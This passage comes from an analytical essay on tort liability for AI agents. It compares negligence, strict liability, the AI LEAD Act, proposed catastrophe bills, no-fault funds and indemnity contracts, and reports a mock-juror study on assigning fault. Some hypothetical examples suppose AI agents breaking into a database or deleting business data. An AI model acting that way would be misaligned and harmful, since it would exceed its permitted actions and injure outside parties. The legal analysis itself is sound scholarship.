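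The second bill covers only catastrophes. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) sets the threshold at 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, from one event or over 12 months. The bill would make developers strictly liable and exempt deployers. A developer that released its model for anyone to download would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes.

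The institute justifies this bill by saying that such harm could be larger than any "victim, deployer, or insurer can absorb". If so, the developer probably could not absorb it either. A developer with $200 million could pay only a fifth of a $1 billion loss, and victims could not collect the rest from exempt deployers. The institute does not mention compulsory insurance in its summary, which Trout proposes for similar disasters. The bill follows the cheapest-cost-avoider test closely but does not ensure that victims are paid.

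| Rule | Who pays the outsider | Standard | Recourse |
|---|---|---|---|
| American negligence law | Any careless firm | Reasonable care | Between careless firms, depending on the state |
| Employer's liability, by analogy | Deployer | A wrong by the agent | Against the developer, if it is liable |
| EU directive | Manufacturer | Defect | Between liable firms, under national law |
| AI LEAD Act | Developer, or deployer if the developer cannot pay | Carelessness, broken promise or defect | Deployer against developer |
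| Institute's product bill | Any firm in the chain that caused the harm | Defect | According to each firm's contribution |
| Institute's catastrophe bill | Developers only | Strict liability | Between developers |

### Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence

Supporters of strict liability argue that victims can seldom prove carelessness and that developers should pay for harm that reasonable precautions don't prevent. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that current negligence law has gaps but would repair it rather than replace it.

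One reason is that AI models can benefit people who pay nothing for them. In an earlier example, an agent was worth $4,000 a year to its deployer and caused $5,000 of expected harm, so strict liability ended its use. Suppose the agent also finds security flaws in public software, and this work is worth $3,000 a year to other people. Society would lose $2,000 a year if the deployer gave it up. Under negligence, a careful developer would not have to add the $5,000 to its price, so the deployer would keep the agent.

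This argument is strongest for agents that do research and security work. An agent that books gym classes does little for strangers, so the usual reason for making its price reflect the harm it causes still applies. Legislatures could also keep strict liability and subsidise work that benefits the public, though they would first have to identify that work.

Ramakrishnan also values the flexibility of negligence. The same model can give advice, write software or act as an agent, and a negligence claim can cover harm from any of these uses. Product liability is harder to apply when a developer releases a model openly or uses it only internally, as OpenAI did in the Medicare breach. The AI LEAD Act might have the same weakness, because a plaintiff claiming a design defect would have to show that a safer design was available when the developer sold or distributed the system.

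Ramakrishnan proposes two changes to negligence law. The first would allow claims for financial or emotional harm when a model behaves much as a human would in committing a serious wrong. The second is a malfunction doctrine, which would apply when a model's behaviour resembles a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly falls short of legitimate expectations of safety. Under this doctrine, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer had been careless.

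These changes would remove much of the difference between negligence and strict liability for misbehaving agents. An agent that broke into a database would count as malfunctioning almost by definition, so the outsider would not need to examine how the developer had trained it. But the outsider could still bear the loss if the developer persuaded the jury that it had been careful. This is the main reason to prefer strict liability for ordinary commercial agents.

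Ramakrishnan thinks neither rule is enough, because the prospect of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. Society currently depends on developers to find these risks.

### Whom mock jurors blame

Even when the law calls for dividing fault, jurors may assign some of it to the AI system, which cannot pay. To test what happens to that share, Nguyen and colleagues recruited 199 Americans online and gave each two of four invented cases. The cases involved a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data.

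Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company behind the AI system, the system's user and the system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. Finally, the researchers explained how different legal rules would turn these percentages into money and let participants revise their answers.

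In the first stage, 69 of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks in both cases blamed the AI system at least once. They blamed it more often when the company had helped cause the harm. Participants assigned the system some fault in 37% of answers about the deleted data, but in fewer than 10% of answers about the weight-loss plan.

One participant first assigned 40% of the fault for the leaked manuscript to the company, 35% to the user, 15% to the AI system and 10% to the victim. In the second stage, the participant lowered the company's share to 30% and raised the user's to 45% and the victim's to 25%. If the victim had lost $1 million and the user had no money, this change could have cost the victim a lot.

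| Second division of fault | Company owes its own share | Company is jointly liable |
|---|---|---|
| Company takes on the AI's 15% | $550,000 | $900,000 |
| The participant's actual answer | $300,000 | $750,000 |

In 71 of the 97 answers (73%) that had blamed the AI system, the company did not take on all of the system's share. This comparison assumes that the company should take on the whole share. A more neutral approach is to increase the other three shares in proportion. By that measure, fault moved disproportionately to the victim or user in 26 of 95 answers (27%). These counts do not show whether companies did worse on average, because other participants may have moved fault towards them.

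Nguyen and colleagues treated the developer and deployer as one company, so their experiment did not test how jurors would divide fault between the two. But some of the users in the experiment were in the position of deployers, such as the editor who gave an author's manuscript to the AI system. Like these users, a deployer might end up with part of the blame that jurors first place on an agent. Real jurors would also hear from lawyers and discuss the case with one another, which could change the result.

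Nguyen and colleagues recommend joint and several liability for companies and users who are careless with generative AI. Jurors might then invent a little fault for a rich company to make it pay everyone's share. In an experiment, few participants changed their answers in this way. Among those told about a rule under which a small change in fault could greatly change the payment, 3.9% of answers crossed the relevant threshold, compared with 2.3% in the control group. With only 13 such changes in total, the experiment is somewhat reassuring but cannot rule out the problem.

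### Combining prevention and compensation

Legislators can combine the two tests by using one rule to compensate the outsider and another to divide the cost between the firms afterwards. Suppose again that supervision costs $2,000 per deployment, so that both alignment and supervision are worthwhile. Assuming that the firms can pay, courts judge reasonable care correctly, and no contract interferes, four possible designs have the following results.

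| Design | Who takes precautions | Remaining yearly harm, and who bears it | Total yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays first and recovers from careless deployers | Both | $2.5 million, developer | $6.5 million |
| Careless firms are jointly liable | Both | $2.5 million, outsiders | $6.5 million |
| Developer is strictly liable, with deployer as fallback | Developer | $5 million, developer | $7 million |
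| No-fault fund with a flat levy | Nobody | $10 million, fund | $10 million |

If the developer pays first, the outsider does not have to work out which firm made the mistake. The developer can spread the loss over its customers, and its right to recover from a careless deployer gives deployers a reason to supervise their agents. The developer often has the logs, so it is better placed than the outsider to show that a deployer was careless. The British rule for self-driving cars uses the opposite order, since the vehicle's insurer pays first and can then pursue the manufacturer.

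Recourse influences poor deployers less. Once the developer has invested, a deployer with $300,000 in assets faces an expected claim of only $1,500 a year, so it will not spend $2,000 on supervision. The outsider still receives full compensation, but the developer bears whatever it cannot recover from the deployer. The developer could then charge small deployers more or require them to insure.

Joint liability protects the outsider only if a firm that can pay is liable. If a careful developer supplied an agent to a careless deployer whose only assets were $300,000, the outsider would recover at most $300,000 of a $1 million loss. Joint liability can also be harsh on a firm that was only slightly at fault. In the Tesla case, it could have made the company liable for the victims' full $129 million loss, less the driver's settlement payment. That may be reasonable for a large developer with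 insurance, but it could bankrupt a small deployer whose developer had become insolvent.

The fallback design protects outsiders when a developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. It does not encourage deployers to supervise their agents while the developer can pay, so its total cost is higher. A legislature could correct this by also keeping deployers liable for their own carelessness.

A no-fault fund pays victims without a lawsuit, as workers' compensation and Logue's proposed statute do. Haykel mentions the American fund for vaccine injuries, which has paid out more than $4 billion since the 1980s. Administrators of a fund for AI agents would have little data for setting levies or benefits. Developers with safe models might not join if the fund were voluntary. Haykel suggests starting with a narrow pilot, such as one for unauthorised payments by financial agents.

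The table shows the worst version of a fund, in which firms pay the same levy whatever they do. A fund can avoid this by recovering its costs from the responsible firms. The American oil spill fund pays victims when the responsible party cannot or will not pay, and then seeks repayment from that party. A similar fund for agents could spread losses and still encourage prevention, but only if another rule made the developer or deployer liable.

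### How contracts can undo the choice

A developer can avoid much of the cost that a statute places on it by requiring deployers to indemnify it (reimburse it for what it has to pay). An injured third party can still claim just as much from the developer, but the contract shifts the incentive to prevent harm from the developer to the deployer.

Suppose the law makes the developer pay first, but the developer's contracts let it recover every loss from the deployer, even one that wasn't careless. If the deployers can pay, the developer saves nothing by investing in alignment. The deployers will supervise but will find it as hard as before to buy alignment, and the total cost will rise from $6.5 million to $7 million. The developer would have a stronger incentive to invest if the deployers were too poor to reimburse it in full. If each could reimburse only $300,000 of a $1 million loss, the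 developer would still bear 70% of the harm, enough to justify its $2 million investment.

Joint liability has the same weakness. A court might decide that the developer should bear 80% of a loss, but an indemnity could pass that share back to the deployer. If the deployer is liable only as a fallback, its contract might limit how much it can recover from the developer. Under a cap like the one in OpenAI's standard business terms, a deployer that had paid $1 million in the developer's place might recover only as much as it had paid in fees over the last twelve months. A fund could also lose its effect, because a higher levy for a bad safety record would cost a developer little if deployers agreed to reimburse all its levies.

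Nguyen and colleagues expect developers and deployers to be able to negotiate how to divide liability, since both are likely to be corporations. That may be true of a bank that buys thousands of agents, but a firm with three employees usually has to accept standard terms. Even the bank may be unable to judge the risk it is taking on.

The AI LEAD Act would bar enforcement of contract terms that waive rights or unreasonably limit liability for harm. This would probably block a very low liability cap, although courts would have to decide what is unreasonable. Whether it would block an indemnity is less clear, because a developer that seeks reimbursement from a deployer remains fully liable to the victim. The institute's product liability bill would void any promise to indemnify the developer of a covered model for liability under the bill. A careless deployer would still have to contribute,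 but a court would set the amount. The catastrophe bill would also void contracts that require others to indemnify the developer.

Under such a ban, a developer might still require each deployer to buy insurance that also covers the developer, which would shift the cost to deployers without an indemnity. A legislature that wants to preserve the developer's incentive would have to ban those insurance requirements too. It should still let developers charge more for their models, because higher prices discourage deployments that do more harm than good. It should also let developers promise to reimburse their customers, as Microsoft did for copyright claims.
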